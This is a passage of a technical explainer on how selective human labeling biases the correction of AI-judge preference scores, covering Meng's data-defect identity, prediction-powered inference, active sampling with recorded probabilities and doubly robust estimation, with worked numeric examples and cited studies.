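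The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any judge and any way of choosing the gold subset. But nobody can calculate ρ from the gold subset alone, because R is always 1 there. The calculation also requires the judge's errors on the other comparisons, which have no human labels.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge reports that A wins 60% of 100,000 comparisons. On the easy 80% of comparisons, it overstates A's win rate by 2 points and disagrees with people 6% of the time. On the hard 20%, it overstates A's win rate by 22 points and disagrees with people 46% of the time. Its overall bias is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6 points, so A's true win rate is 54%.

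A team now collects 1,000 human labels. The result depends on how many of them fall on hard comparisons:

| Gold subset | Average judge error | Corrected win rate | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% hard, as in a random draw | 6 points | 54% | 0 |
| 80% hard | 18 points | 42% | −12 points |
| All easy | 2 points | 58% | +4 points |

The raw judge average is only 6 points off, which is closer than the estimate corrected with the 80%-hard subset. That corrected estimate would also lead the team to conclude that people prefer B. Each extra ten percentage points of hard comparisons in the gold subset lowers the corrected estimate by two points, and once hard comparisons make up over half of the subset, the correction makes the estimate less accurate than the raw average. Weighting by known labeling probabilities can fix the estimate from the 80%-hard subset, but not the one from the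 all-easy subset, which has no hard comparisons to weight.

A correlation of only about 0.033 produces the 12-point error. Judge error is −1, 0 or 1, so its mean square equals the overall disagreement rate, 0.14. Subtracting the square of the mean error, 0.06², gives a variance of 0.136, so σ is about 0.37. With p = 0.01, the square-root factor is √99, or about 9.95. The correlation is therefore 0.12 / (9.95 × 0.37), or about 0.033.

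A correlation of 0.033 is far larger than random sampling typically produces, which is around 1/√(N − 1), or 0.003 here. Most research would still treat it as negligible, since it means that one variable accounts for about a thousandth of the variance of the other. Under random sampling, Mozer's variance formula for the difference estimator, (1 − n/N)σ²/n, gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 12-point error is roughly ten standard errors.

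Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For a fixed error of 12 points, this is σ²/0.12², or about 9, so the 1,000 labels in the 80%-hard subset give an estimate about as accurate as one from nine labels drawn at random.

### Why more labels make the interval worse

If the team keeps choosing comparisons the same way, the estimate stays at 42%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points with 1,000 labels and ±1.2 points with 10,000, both around 42%. Meng describes such an interval as "precisely centered at a wrong location". The estimate starts to improve only after 25,000 labels, when the team has labeled all 20,000 hard comparisons and has to add easy ones.

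The correlation has risen from 0.033 to 0.11 by 10,000 labels, because the same lopsided mix now covers a tenth of the pool. If it had stayed at 0.033, the error would have dropped to 3.6 points, which would still be ten standard errors of a random sample of 10,000. Measured in those standard errors, the error is ρ√(N − 1), which depends on the pool size N but not on the number of labels n, so for a given correlation it grows with the size of the pool.

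Election polls provide real examples, because they can later be compared with the actual vote. Meng used 2016 survey data to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible US voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 adults. The survey's organizers had matched each adult drawn from census data to a similar person in an online panel, using characteristics such as gender and race. Trump voters were still underrepresented. The average correlation across states was −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. In Texas, the 4,222 respondents were equivalent to a random sample of 19, and the effective sample size in every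 state was between 12 and 22. These effective sizes were calculated from all respondents, including people who didn't vote, which exaggerates the loss somewhat.

Chooi also used the correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates, which cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. A team could do the same for its judge if it had an older batch that people had labeled in full. But the method relies on the selection staying the same, and Chooi attributes the good result to the similarity of the two elections.

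The identity has limits as a measure of data quality. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended a large COVID-19 survey against criticism based on it. They objected that the identity applies only to estimating a population average and doesn't account for measurement error. Both objections carry over to preference data. An annotator's mistaken click counts as a true preference under the identity. If a team only wants to know which of two models is better, a 12-point error in both win rates cancels out, but it is hard to know without random labels whether the selection distorted both by the same amount.

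### When selection is harmless

The correction remains unbiased when the judge's error is unrelated to whether a comparison is labeled, even if the labeled comparisons are very different from the rest. Suppose 20% of the pool is coding prompts, but annotators with a technical background label a gold subset that is 80% coding. If the judge overstates A's win rate by 6 points on both coding and non-coding prompts, the average judge error in the gold subset is still 6 points in expectation. The corrected win rate would therefore be unbiased, even though a check on topics would show that the gold subset doesn't match the pool.

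Conversely, a gold subset can match the pool on topic, length and language and still produce a wrong correction. This happens if, within each topic, annotators mostly received comparisons that are hard for the judge. The sample in Chooi's survey likewise resembled the adult population on the matched characteristics but not in its votes.

Meng explains the harmless cases by noting that a correlation is zero whenever one of the two variables is constant. Here the variables are a comparison's chance of being labeled and the judge's expected error. Random sampling makes the first constant. If labeling depends only on recorded features, it is enough for the expected error to be the same whatever those features are. Doubly robust estimators need only one of the two to be constant after adjustment. Even that need not hold exactly, as long as the remaining variation in one is uncorrelated with the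 remaining variation in the other. Meng warns, however, that finding no correlation among the labeled cases alone is not enough.

When labels are not missing completely at random (MCAR), an analyst can also estimate the average for only the kind of case that gets labeled, instead of the full population, as Zhao and Candès (2025) do in *Imputation-Powered Inference*. For a win rate, their estimator is still right for that group if the judge's average verdict is the same on labeled and unlabeled comparisons. They call the general condition first-moment MCAR. It is easier to check than the condition on judge error because the judge's verdicts are known for every comparison. But a win rate for the comparisons that happened to get labels is often not what the developer wanted.

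### Whether the human labels alone do better

If the gold subset may not be a random sample, one could drop the judge and average the human labels. Whether this helps depends on what determined which examples were labeled.

Song and colleagues tested the case where labeling depends on the outcome. They took 46,418 housing records with known prices and hid most of the prices. Houses above the 60th or 80th price percentile were two, five or ten times as likely to keep their labels as the others. With the 80th-percentile cutoff and the tenfold difference, the top fifth of houses would make up about 71% of a small labeled sample. They then used six methods to estimate how price varies with income, nighttime light and road length. Five were PPI and its relatives, including PPI++ and versions with cross-fitting, and the sixth used only the labeled houses.

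All six analyses gave biased estimates. The labels-only analysis often did no better than the others, and Song and colleagues attributed estimates that were close to the truth to coincidence. The labeled and unlabeled groups differed more when selection favored expensive houses more strongly, but moving the cutoff had no consistent effect on the bias. Song and colleagues plot the biases but do not list their sizes in a table.

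Suppose the chance that a comparison gets a human label depends on which answer people prefer. The judge from the first section agrees with people on 90% of the comparisons where they prefer A and 70% of those where they prefer B. People prefer A and B equally often, but a comparison is twice as likely to be labeled if they prefer A. The human labels alone then give A a win rate of 67%. The judge's average error is −10 points where people prefer A and +30 points where they prefer B, so its average error on the gold subset is about 3 points instead of the true 10. Subtracting 3 points from the judge's 60% win rate for A gives a PPI estimate of 57%, which is 7 points too high, compared with 17 for the human labels alone.

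If labeling depends only on the human answer, the PPI bias is the labels-only bias multiplied by the sum of the judge's two error rates, (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₀). Any judge better than chance therefore reduces the bias, but only a perfect judge removes it.

Selection by difficulty can have the opposite result. In the worked example, suppose people prefer A 54% of the time on both easy and hard comparisons, so that the judge prefers A 56% of the time on easy ones and 76% on hard ones. If 80% of the gold subset is hard, the human average is still the correct 54%, but the PPI estimate is 42%. Because the judge is nearly useless on hard comparisons, the PPI++ tuning rule sets λ to about 0.25. This raises the estimate to 51%, which is still less accurate than the human average alone.

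Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, found the same pattern in medical data. Doctors order many laboratory tests because they suspect a problem. Only 26% of 97,210 participants had a result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The researchers simulated ten patterns of missing results and compared four prediction-based methods with five traditional ones. In some settings where results were missing not at random (MNAR), the prediction-based methods produced too many false associations, while an analysis of only the measured patients remained valid.

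This qualifies the result from the housing data, where every method failed. Chen and colleagues conclude that when an analyst is wrong about the missingness mechanism, prediction-based methods keep their advantage only under two conditions. The prediction error must be independent of whether the outcome was measured, and so must the variables under study, given the other recorded variables. The first condition is a stronger version of the zero-correlation condition for a win rate. Without knowing what drove the selection, a team can't tell whether the average of its human labels or its corrected estimate is closer to the truth. A large gap between them suggests that at least one is wrong, but bounds on the possible bias are more informative.

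### The same error in a training loss

The covariance also appears when a developer trains on the corrected loss. Let s be the model's log-odds that people prefer A. The loss on a comparison with label t can be written as log(1 + exp(s)) − t × s, so replacing the judge's label with the human's changes the loss by e × s. Training follows the gradient, which is the effect of a small change in each model weight. Let g be the effect of one weight on s. The gradient of the corrected loss then differs from the gradient that human labels on every comparison would give by

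(covariance of R and e × g) / p.

For a model that learns a single number for all comparisons, g is 1 and the covariance is the same as before. With the gold subset that is 80% hard, such a model would learn that A has a 42% chance of winning instead of 54%. In Bradley-Terry scores, A would trail B by 0.32 when it should lead by 0.16.

The error is different for a model that can distinguish hard comparisons from easy ones. The debiased loss of Pham and colleagues would use the overall labeled share of 1%, but annotators labeled 4% of the hard comparisons, so these receive four times the correction they need. With the judge's rates from the previous example, the average training label on hard comparisons is 76 − 4 × 22 = −12%. Negative labels push the model toward a 100% probability that B is better. Easy comparisons receive a quarter of the correction they need, and their average label is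 55.5%, close to the true 54%. Most of the error is therefore on the hard comparisons, even though they have most of the human labels.

Some methods apply the correction to gradients. *PPI-SVRG* (2026) combines PPI with a standard technique for reducing noise in gradient steps, and treats the judge-based term as a control variate. In its analysis, the judge's quality affects the error that remains after training but not how fast training converges. Under selective labeling, however, the judge-based term no longer averages zero, so reducing noise would make training converge more reliably to the wrong weights.

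Training requires the gold subset to meet a stricter condition than estimating a win rate does, because the covariance has to be zero for every weight in the model. In the coding example, the corrected win rate was right, but a loss that uses a constant labeling probability would subtract 24 points on coding and 1.5 on everything else, instead of 6 on both. A team can therefore check its overall win rate against fresh random labels, find no error, and still train a model on badly distorted preferences.

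## How can a model choose what humans label without breaking the correction?

A model can set the probability that people label each comparison, as long as the final selection is random. These probabilities can be very unequal, but they must all be above zero and the team must record them. Weighting each label by the inverse of its recorded probability then keeps the correction unbiased.

### Why uncertain comparisons go to people

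A human label is most useful where the AI judge is likely to be wrong. In the running example, people disagree with the judge on 46% of hard comparisons and 6% of easy ones, so a label on a hard comparison is almost eight times as likely to reveal a mistake.

Some pipelines therefore route comparisons, sending the uncertain ones to people and keeping the AI label on the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built one that works as follows:

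1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. The pipeline ranks the pairs by margin, which is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other one.
3. If the margin is large, GPT-4o's label is probably right and the pipeline keeps it. If the margin is strongly negative, the label is probably wrong and the pipeline flips it without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from where the flipped ones end.
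4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with comfortable margins. The cycle then repeats.

On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, this raised accuracy on held-out human preferences from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of forum-post summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. When humans labeled 6% of the pairs, accuracy rose 15.9 times as much as it did with randomly chosen human labels on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

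Targeting was only part of the reason for the improvement. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds of targeted labeling without repeating the human labels or discarding doubtful AI labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline kept the AI label on every pair that humans didn't label, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing uncertain pairs.

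The uncertain comparisons sometimes go to language models instead of people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that retrieves new pairs resembling human-labeled pairs on which the current reward model does badly. It retrieves up to eight for each pair the model gets wrong, but only one for a pair the model gets right with 90% confidence. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in their prompts as examples. Those human labels would make a poor gold subset for measuring the same models' errors, because they were already in the models' prompts.

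### Why a fixed cutoff cannot be repaired

RLTHF is meant to produce cleaner training data and applies no bias correction. The problem arises if a team later uses human labels from such a pipeline as a gold subset.

Suppose a team in the running example labels the 1,000 comparisons on which the judge is least certain. If these are typical hard comparisons, the judge overstates A's win rate by 22 points on them. Plain PPI subtracts those 22 points and gives an estimate of 60 − 22 = 38%, but the true win rate is 54%.

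Inverse probability weighting does not help. The rule was certain to choose these 1,000 comparisons, so each has a labeling probability of 1 and a weight of 1. The other 99,000 have a probability of zero, so overlap fails and no set of weights can represent them. The weighted correction adds up the errors on the 1,000 comparisons and divides by 100,000, which gives a correction of 0.22 points and a corrected win rate of 59.8%. This is the same as using the human label for the 1,000 comparisons and the judge's label for all the others.

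Adding a small random sample of the remaining comparisons would restore overlap, but the estimate would be imprecise. If the team labels the 900 most uncertain comparisons, all of them hard, and 100 drawn at random from the other 99,100, the weighted estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 3.6 points, three times that of 1,000 random labels. This is because the 900 comparisons make up less than 1% of the pool, and the estimate for the rest relies on only 100 labels.

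RLTHF includes something close to such a sample. Before the first round, people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all with large margins, to confirm that GPT-4o has broadly understood the task. If the team drew these pairs at random and recorded their selection probabilities, the checked pairs could represent the high-margin pairs in a correction. However, each checked pair would have a weight above 1,000, and the pairs that the pipeline flips automatically would need their own sample.

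### Randomizing the choice

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the model set probabilities instead of making the choice itself. For a win rate, their method has five steps:

1. Give every comparison an uncertainty score u, an estimate of how large the judge's error is likely to be.
2. Turn the scores into labeling probabilities π that are proportional to u and add up to the number of labels the team can afford.
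3. Flip a biased coin for each comparison, which comes up "label" with probability π.
4. Record π for every comparison, and collect human labels for the ones the coins selected.
5. Compute the weighted estimate below.

With R again 1 for labeled comparisons and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

active estimate = average over all N comparisons of [j + R × (h − j)/π].

If every comparison has the same probability, n/N, this is PPI apart from random variation in the number of labels.

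The proof again treats the comparisons and both of their labels as fixed, so that only the coin flips vary.

1. The expected value of R is π, so the expected value of R × (h − j)/π is h − j.
2. The expected value of the whole bracket is therefore j + (h − j) = h.
3. The average of h over all N comparisons is the true win rate.

The correction still works if the judge is as bad as before, and even if the uncertainty scores are equally bad, because any nonzero π cancels in line 1. The cancellation fails if π is zero or if the recorded π isn't the real probability of getting a label, for example because annotators skip some of the comparisons they receive. A team that never recorded π has to estimate it, which requires further assumptions.

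This repairs the running example. To get a gold subset that is 80% hard, the team gives each of the 20,000 hard comparisons a probability of 0.04 and each of the 80,000 easy ones a probability of 0.0025. It expects 800 hard labels with a weight of 25 each and 200 easy labels with a weight of 400 each. The expected correction is

(800 × 25 × 22 + 200 × 400 × 2) / 100,000 = 6 points,

and the corrected win rate is 60 − 6 = 54%. Without weights, the same labels gave 42%.

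Zrnic and Candès apply the same weights to a loss, dividing the residual on each labeled example by its own π. In DeDPO, this would replace the constant factor N/n, so the new label on a gold comparison would be j + (h − j)/π. The average training label would then be right among both hard and easy comparisons, unlike with the constant factor. But individual labels become more extreme. If the judge's label is 0.7 and the human's is 0, the new label is about −69 at a uniform probability of 0.01 and about −279 at 0.0025. The expected loss is correct for any fixed model parameters, but such labels would add a lot of noise to each training step, and a correct expected loss does not show whether active selection produces better models.

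### The best labeling probabilities

Any set of positive probabilities gives an unbiased estimate, so the team can choose the set that gives the smallest variance. A coin that comes up with probability π has a variance of π(1 − π). The estimate multiplies its outcome by the judge's error divided by π, so the comparison contributes e² × (1/π − 1). Since the coins are independent, these contributions add up:

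variance = (1/N²) × sum over all N comparisons of e² × (1/π − 1).

Zrnic and Candès also treat the pool as a sample from a larger population, which adds the variance of h divided by N. With 100,000 comparisons, that term is negligible here.

The variance is large when a comparison has a large error and a small probability of being labeled. Raising π on one comparison by a tiny amount lowers the sum by e²/π² times that amount. At the best allocation, this gain must be the same for every comparison, since otherwise the team could move probability to where it helps more. The best π is therefore proportional to the size of the error. The team doesn't know the error until the human label arrives, so the best usable rule makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, given what the team knows about the comparison.

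In the running example, the expected squared error is again the disagreement rate. Its square root is 0.68 for hard comparisons and 0.24 for easy ones, so a hard comparison should be about 2.8 times as likely to get a label as an easy one. In the 80%-hard design, it was 16 times as likely. With 1,000 labels, the best labeling probabilities are about 0.020 for hard comparisons and 0.0074 for easy ones, and about 41% of the labels go to hard comparisons.

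For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use a score proportional to the model's own probability of being wrong, not to the square root of that probability. If those probabilities are accurate, this rule favors uncertain cases more than their theory recommends. In the running example, it would make hard comparisons 7.7 times as likely to be labeled, and about 66% of the labels would go to hard comparisons.

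The best rule also depends on what the team wants to estimate. For one weight in a regression, Zrnic and Candès multiply the expected error by the example's influence on that weight. A comparison that the judge often gets wrong may not be worth labeling if it barely affects the estimate.

In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend the method to quantities that average over groups of labeled items, such as a rank correlation, which compares items two at a time. The relevant error is then an item's effect on that average, which can be small even when the item's prediction error is large. The weights also multiply, so two items with labeling probabilities of 0.0025 have a joint weight of 160,000. To limit the resulting noise, Wang and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of groups, which makes the estimate unbiased only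 in large samples.

### Comparing designs of 1,000 labels

When comparisons fall into known groups, a team can fix the number of labels per group and draw at random within each one. This removes the chance variation in how many labels each group gets. The correction is then 0.8 times the average judge error on the easy labels plus 0.2 times the average on the hard ones, and its standard error is

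√(0.8² × 0.244² / easy labels + 0.2² × 0.642² / hard labels),

where 0.244 and 0.642 are the standard deviations of judge error within the two groups. All of the following designs are unbiased:

| Design | Hard labels | Easy labels | Standard error | Labels needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the pool | 200 | 800 | 1.14 points | 1,000 |
| Near the optimum | 400 | 600 | 1.02 points | 810 |
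| Proportional to disagreement | 660 | 340 | 1.17 points | 1,050 |
| 80% hard | 800 | 200 | 1.45 points | 1,630 |

Moderate oversampling of hard comparisons reduces the number of labels needed by about a fifth. Once hard comparisons make up more than about 63% of the gold subset, the design is less precise than proportional sampling. The 80%-hard design needs 63% more labels than proportional sampling for the same precision. Errors are rare among easy comparisons, but these comparisons make up four fifths of the pool, and 200 labels are too few to measure their average error well. Weighting removes the bias from uneven sampling but can't recover the lost precision.

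The number of human labels that can be saved depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. If the judge erred equally often on both groups, proportional sampling would be best and uncertainty scores would not help. In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, the saving was often larger than a fifth. They estimated approval of the two candidates' messaging after the 2020 US presidential election, using a model that predicted each person's answer from demographic data. Active sampling needed about 25% fewer answers than PPI with uniform sampling to get an interval of the same width. In an analysis of age and income in census data, it needed over 60% fewer. Coverage was close to or above the intended 90%.

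### Updating the rule as labels arrive

A team may want to change the labeling probabilities as it learns where the judge fails. For example, if the first 200 labels show many errors on coding prompts, it could raise the probability of labeling the remaining coding prompts. The labeled comparisons are then no longer independent, because earlier labels affect which comparisons are labeled later.

The estimate is still unbiased if each probability π depends only on the past. Before comparison t, the team fixes π and the judge's label j using only earlier results. The coin flip for this comparison is independent of those results, so the three-line proof applies and the comparison's expected contribution is h. This holds after every possible history, so it also holds on average over all histories. Statisticians call such a process a martingale.

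The judge can change under the same condition. The team can fine-tune it on each batch of human labels after using that batch to measure the errors of the earlier version. No version of the judge is then tested on labels it was trained on, so the team doesn't need cross-fitting. But the team has to keep the original j and π for each comparison. If it reruns the final judge over the whole pool and puts its new labels into the formula, the correction will measure the judge's errors on the same human labels it was trained on.

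A valid confidence interval requires more than an unbiased estimate. Zrnic and Candès assume that the judge and the labeling rule stabilize over time, and that no single comparison contributes a large share of the variance.

The election survey test of updating started with a model trained on only 10 answers. Updating it after every 100 new answers reduced the number of answers needed by about 30% to 35% compared with uniform sampling, and by 40% to 45% compared with active sampling that kept the original model. These figures imply that active sampling with the poor original model needed roughly a sixth more answers than uniform sampling.

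### When the uncertainty scores are poor

Bad scores can make the estimate very noisy, though they do not bias it. Suppose an overconfident judge rates the hard comparisons in the running example as nearly certain. The hard comparisons then get a labeling probability of 0.0005, and the easy ones get about 0.0124. The team expects only 10 hard labels, each with a weight of 2,000. The standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 1.2 for uniform coin flips.

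The simplest protection is to mix the active rule with a uniform one. Zrnic and Candès set each probability to

(1 − τ) × active probability + τ × n/N,

and use τ = 0.5 by default when updating the model as labels arrive. In the overconfident case, this raises the probability for hard comparisons to about 0.005 and reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. In general, no weight can exceed 1/τ times the uniform weight, so with τ = 0.5 the variance is at most about twice what uniform sampling would give. Mixing also helps if the scores are accurate but the rule is too aggressive. Applied to the rule proportional to disagreement, it lowers the share of hard labels from 66% to 43%, which is close to the optimum.

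A fixed τ gives up some precision when the scores are good. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, therefore choose the mixture from data:

1. Label a first batch of examples, which counts toward the budget, and use it to fit a model of the judge's squared error.
2. Define a range of rules running from fully active to uniform. Their preferred range multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them.
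3. For each rule in the range, calculate the variance under the least favorable errors that are still within a set distance of the fitted ones.
4. Use the rule for which this worst case is smallest.

Cross-validation sets the distance in step 3. If errors are hard to predict from the first batch, the distance is large and the chosen rule is close to uniform. In the running example, with accurate error rates and no allowance for mistakes in them, the best rule would lie about 63% of the way from the 80%-hard design to uniform sampling. It would make hard comparisons 2.8 times as likely as easy ones to get a label, which matches the theoretical ratio.

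Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the mixture is at least as precise as both active and uniform sampling if the procedure finds the best point in the range. In their experiments on survey, census and text data, the mixture was essentially never worse than either. They note that a badly chosen distance can put the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

The scores can also be improved. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, ask a language model for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human labels arrive, a small model learns to predict the squared error from this stated confidence, and each example's probability of being labeled by a human is proportional to the square root of the prediction. If the stated confidence is 95% but the labels are wrong a third of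 the time, the small model can learn this. The researchers also tune λ, as in PPI++.

With 500 human labels on five questions about politeness, climate headlines and political bias, this method raised the effective number of labels by 30% to 319%. Its confidence intervals contained the true value 91% to 97% of the time, against a target of 90%. With uniform sampling and GPT-4o's labels, the change in the effective number of labels ranged from a 17% loss to a 61% gain. Part of the difference comes from weighting rather than from choosing what to label, because the uniform version used the GPT-4o labels at full strength, with λ fixed at 1. For the share of right-leaning articles, this method gained 64% and uniform sampling gained 61%.

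According to the abstract, the results are no less accurate than those from human labels alone, but according to the discussion, badly chosen probabilities can make the estimate worse than uniformly sampled human labels would. Tuning λ guarantees only that, for a given set of labeling probabilities, using the machine labels doesn't make the estimate worse. When Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the confidence scores, the gain shrank but remained positive. This is a mild test, though, because random noise doesn't create a type of example on which the model is consistently overconfident. When Li and colleagues converted the same GPT-4o confidence scores directly into labeling probabilities, without learning the errors first, standard active sampling often produced wide intervals.

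### Drawing from the whole pool

The sequential method goes through the comparisons in a fixed order and can't return to one it has skipped. A team that has the complete pool from the start doesn't need this restriction. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) draw one item at a time from all those still unlabeled, giving higher probabilities to items the current model is uncertain about.

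Each draw produces its own estimate of the win rate. The method adds up the human labels collected before the draw and the current judge's labels for the other comparisons, adds the newly measured h − j divided by the probability of that draw, and divides the total by N. Averaged over all possible draws, the weighted term equals the sum of h − j over the unlabeled comparisons, which is the amount needed to correct the total of the judge's labels. Each estimate is therefore unbiased, and the final result is the average of these estimates.

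The team also gets exactly the number of labels it planned. With coin flips the number varies, which adds noise when the judge's errors mostly go in one direction. Wu and colleagues calculate how much for an ideal case in which the sampling probabilities are proportional to the true size of each error and only a very small share of the pool is labeled. Coin flips then multiply the variance by 1/(1 − b²), where b is the average error divided by the average absolute error. In the running example b is 6/14, or 0.43, so coin flips would increase the variance by about 22%.

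They compared the methods on eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including two sets of benchmark questions that measure language models' accuracy. They excluded one dataset from the efficiency comparison because its intervals were unreliable. On five of the remaining seven, Pro-Active Inference was more precise than the sequential method at all ten label budgets. It did less well against simpler methods. It beat PPI with uniform sampling on four datasets, including both benchmark sets, but was clearly worse on the other three. On two of those three, it was also worse than uniform sampling without a model.

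Updating the model seems to explain much of this. On the three datasets where the method lost to PPI, the first update made the model's predictions worse on average. When Wu and colleagues kept the original model throughout, the method beat PPI on all three. On the three datasets where updates improved the predictions, keeping the original model removed the method's advantage. A team should therefore check whether fine-tuning on new labels improves its judge before letting the updated judge choose more comparisons. Wu and colleagues checked this with the full set of true labels, which a team wouldn't have, so it would need a pilot sample.

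### Rare and confident errors

The excluded dataset contains 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, intervals meant to have 95% coverage contained the true fraud rate 64.6% of the time for Pro-Active Inference, 82.0% for the sequential method, and 63.4% for a related active method. For uniform sampling, the figure was 92.1%, with or without a model.

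Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is frauds that the model confidently misses. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so an active rule may rarely choose them. A sample with none of these frauds underestimates the fraud rate. It also underestimates the standard error, because it lacks the large weighted errors that should widen the interval.

Both Pro-Active Inference and the sequential method already used half uniform sampling, so mixing in uniform sampling did not prevent the failure. This mix guarantees each transaction only about half the chance of a label it would have under fully uniform sampling, or 1.25% here. If all 39 missed frauds had only this minimum chance, about 60% of samples would contain none of them, compared with 37% under uniform sampling. Even uniform sampling would find only 5.6 frauds on average, which is very few for a standard interval.

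An AI judge could fail in the same way if it is confidently wrong about a rare type of prompt. The estimate would still be unbiased over many repetitions, but most individual samples could miss the problem and produce a narrow interval. If the team can identify the prompt type in advance, it can reserve a fixed number of labels for those prompts, whatever the judge's confidence. For types the team cannot identify, it needs a larger random sample.

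## Can a convenience sample be corrected after collection?

Many gold subsets come with no record of labeling probabilities. A team may reuse a preference dataset from two years ago, label the traffic of a single product, or have staff judge whatever prompts are at hand. An analyst can still use such labels to correct an AI judge by estimating the probabilities afterwards. The correction depends on two assumptions that a team drawing its own random sample can guarantee. The recorded features must account for every link between labeling and the human judgment (MAR), and every kind of comparison in the target population must have had some chance of getting a label (overlap).

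### Estimating the missing probabilities

The usual procedure is to fit a classifier on all the comparisons to predict which ones have human labels, using recorded features such as topic, language, length and the judge's verdict. Its predicted probability, π̂, replaces the recorded probability of being labeled. In the running example, 800 of the 20,000 hard comparisons and 200 of the 80,000 easy ones have labels, so a classifier with difficulty as a feature will estimate probabilities of 4% and 0.25%.

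Comparisons in an old dataset were never in the new pool, so they had no actual probability of being drawn from it. The analyst can still combine the two sets and train the classifier to estimate the probability π̂ that a comparison came from the old one. Weighting each old comparison by (1 − π̂)/π̂ makes the old data represent the new pool, while 1/π̂ makes them represent the combined set, which is nearly the same as the new pool if the old dataset is relatively small.

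*The Measurement Revolution* (2026) compares MAR to "selection on observables", the assumption economists make when they estimate a treatment's effect without a randomized trial. For an old dataset, this assumption means that, on average, the target population would answer comparisons with the same features the same way as the old annotators did. If the annotators were paid crowd workers and the target population is the product's customers, that may be false no matter how well the prompts match.

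Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, state a stricter condition for text and images. Among examples with the same recorded features, whether an example is labeled must be unrelated to both the human judgment and the text itself. If the features are topic and language, any two Spanish coding prompts must have had the same chance of being labeled, whatever their wording. Drawing prompts at random within each topic and language meets this condition. If staff pick prompts that look interesting, the condition fails unless the analyst adds features that capture what made those prompts interesting.

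### Why two models are better than one

The doubly robust estimator uses a second model, which predicts the human label. Let m be the predicted chance that people prefer A. It can be the judge's own verdict, or the output of a model that learned from the gold labels with the judge's verdict as one input. Then

doubly robust estimate = average over all N comparisons of [m + R × (h − m)/π̂].

With m = j and recorded probabilities, this is the active estimate from the previous section.

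We can find the bias by considering all comparisons with the same features. Let μ be the share of these on which people prefer A, and let π be the true probability that a comparison is labeled. We treat both models as fixed, which cross-fitting makes reasonable.

1. The expected value of R × (h − m) is π(μ − m). **This line uses MAR:** among comparisons with the same features, the labeled ones have the same average human judgment as the rest.
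2. The expected value of the bracket is therefore m + π(μ − m)/π̂.
3. Subtracting the true value μ leaves (m − μ) − (m − μ)π/π̂, which equals (m − μ)(π̂ − π)/π̂.

Averaging over the whole pool gives

bias = average over all N comparisons of (m − μ) × (π̂ − π)/π̂.

The first factor is the error in the predicted human label, and the second is the relative error in the labeling probability. A comparison adds no bias if either factor is zero, so the total bias is zero if this holds for every comparison. But if some kind of comparison had no chance of being labeled, π is zero and the second factor is 1 for any positive π̂, so the full prediction error remains for those comparisons.

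In the running example, people prefer A on 54% of both easy and hard comparisons, while the judge prefers A on 56% of the easy ones and 76% of the hard ones. The table gives the expected estimate for nine combinations of models. In each pair of numbers, the first is for easy comparisons and the second is for hard ones.

| Predicted preference for A | Probabilities right (0.25%, 4%) | Partly right (0.75%, 2%) | Constant (1%, 1%) |
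|---|---|---|---|
| Right (54%, 54%) | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Half the judge's error removed (55%, 65%) | 54% | 52.3% | 48% |
| Raw judge (56%, 76%) | 54% | 50.7% | 42% |

The bottom right cell is plain PPI, with its 12-point error. Improving both models halfway reduces the error to 1.7 points. But when both models are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than the predictions alone. In the middle row, the predictions average 57%, 3 points too high, and correcting them with the constant probability gives 48%, 6 points too low.

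A confidence interval is harder to justify than the estimate. Dell and Rambachan point out that estimating the labeling probabilities reduces robustness somewhat, because both models' errors must then shrink fast enough as data accumulate, for example at about n^(−1/4). With 1,000 labels, that rate gives errors of around 0.18, whose product is about 0.03, the same size as the sampling error 1/√1,000. If both errors shrink more slowly, the bias eventually exceeds the width of the interval. This requirement does not apply when the labeling probabilities are known.

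Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* that if only one model is correct, the estimate still converges, but the usual confidence interval is valid only if that model converges quickly. In practice, this tends to require a simple model with few parameters, which usually rules out a flexible text classifier.

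### What each method assumes is known

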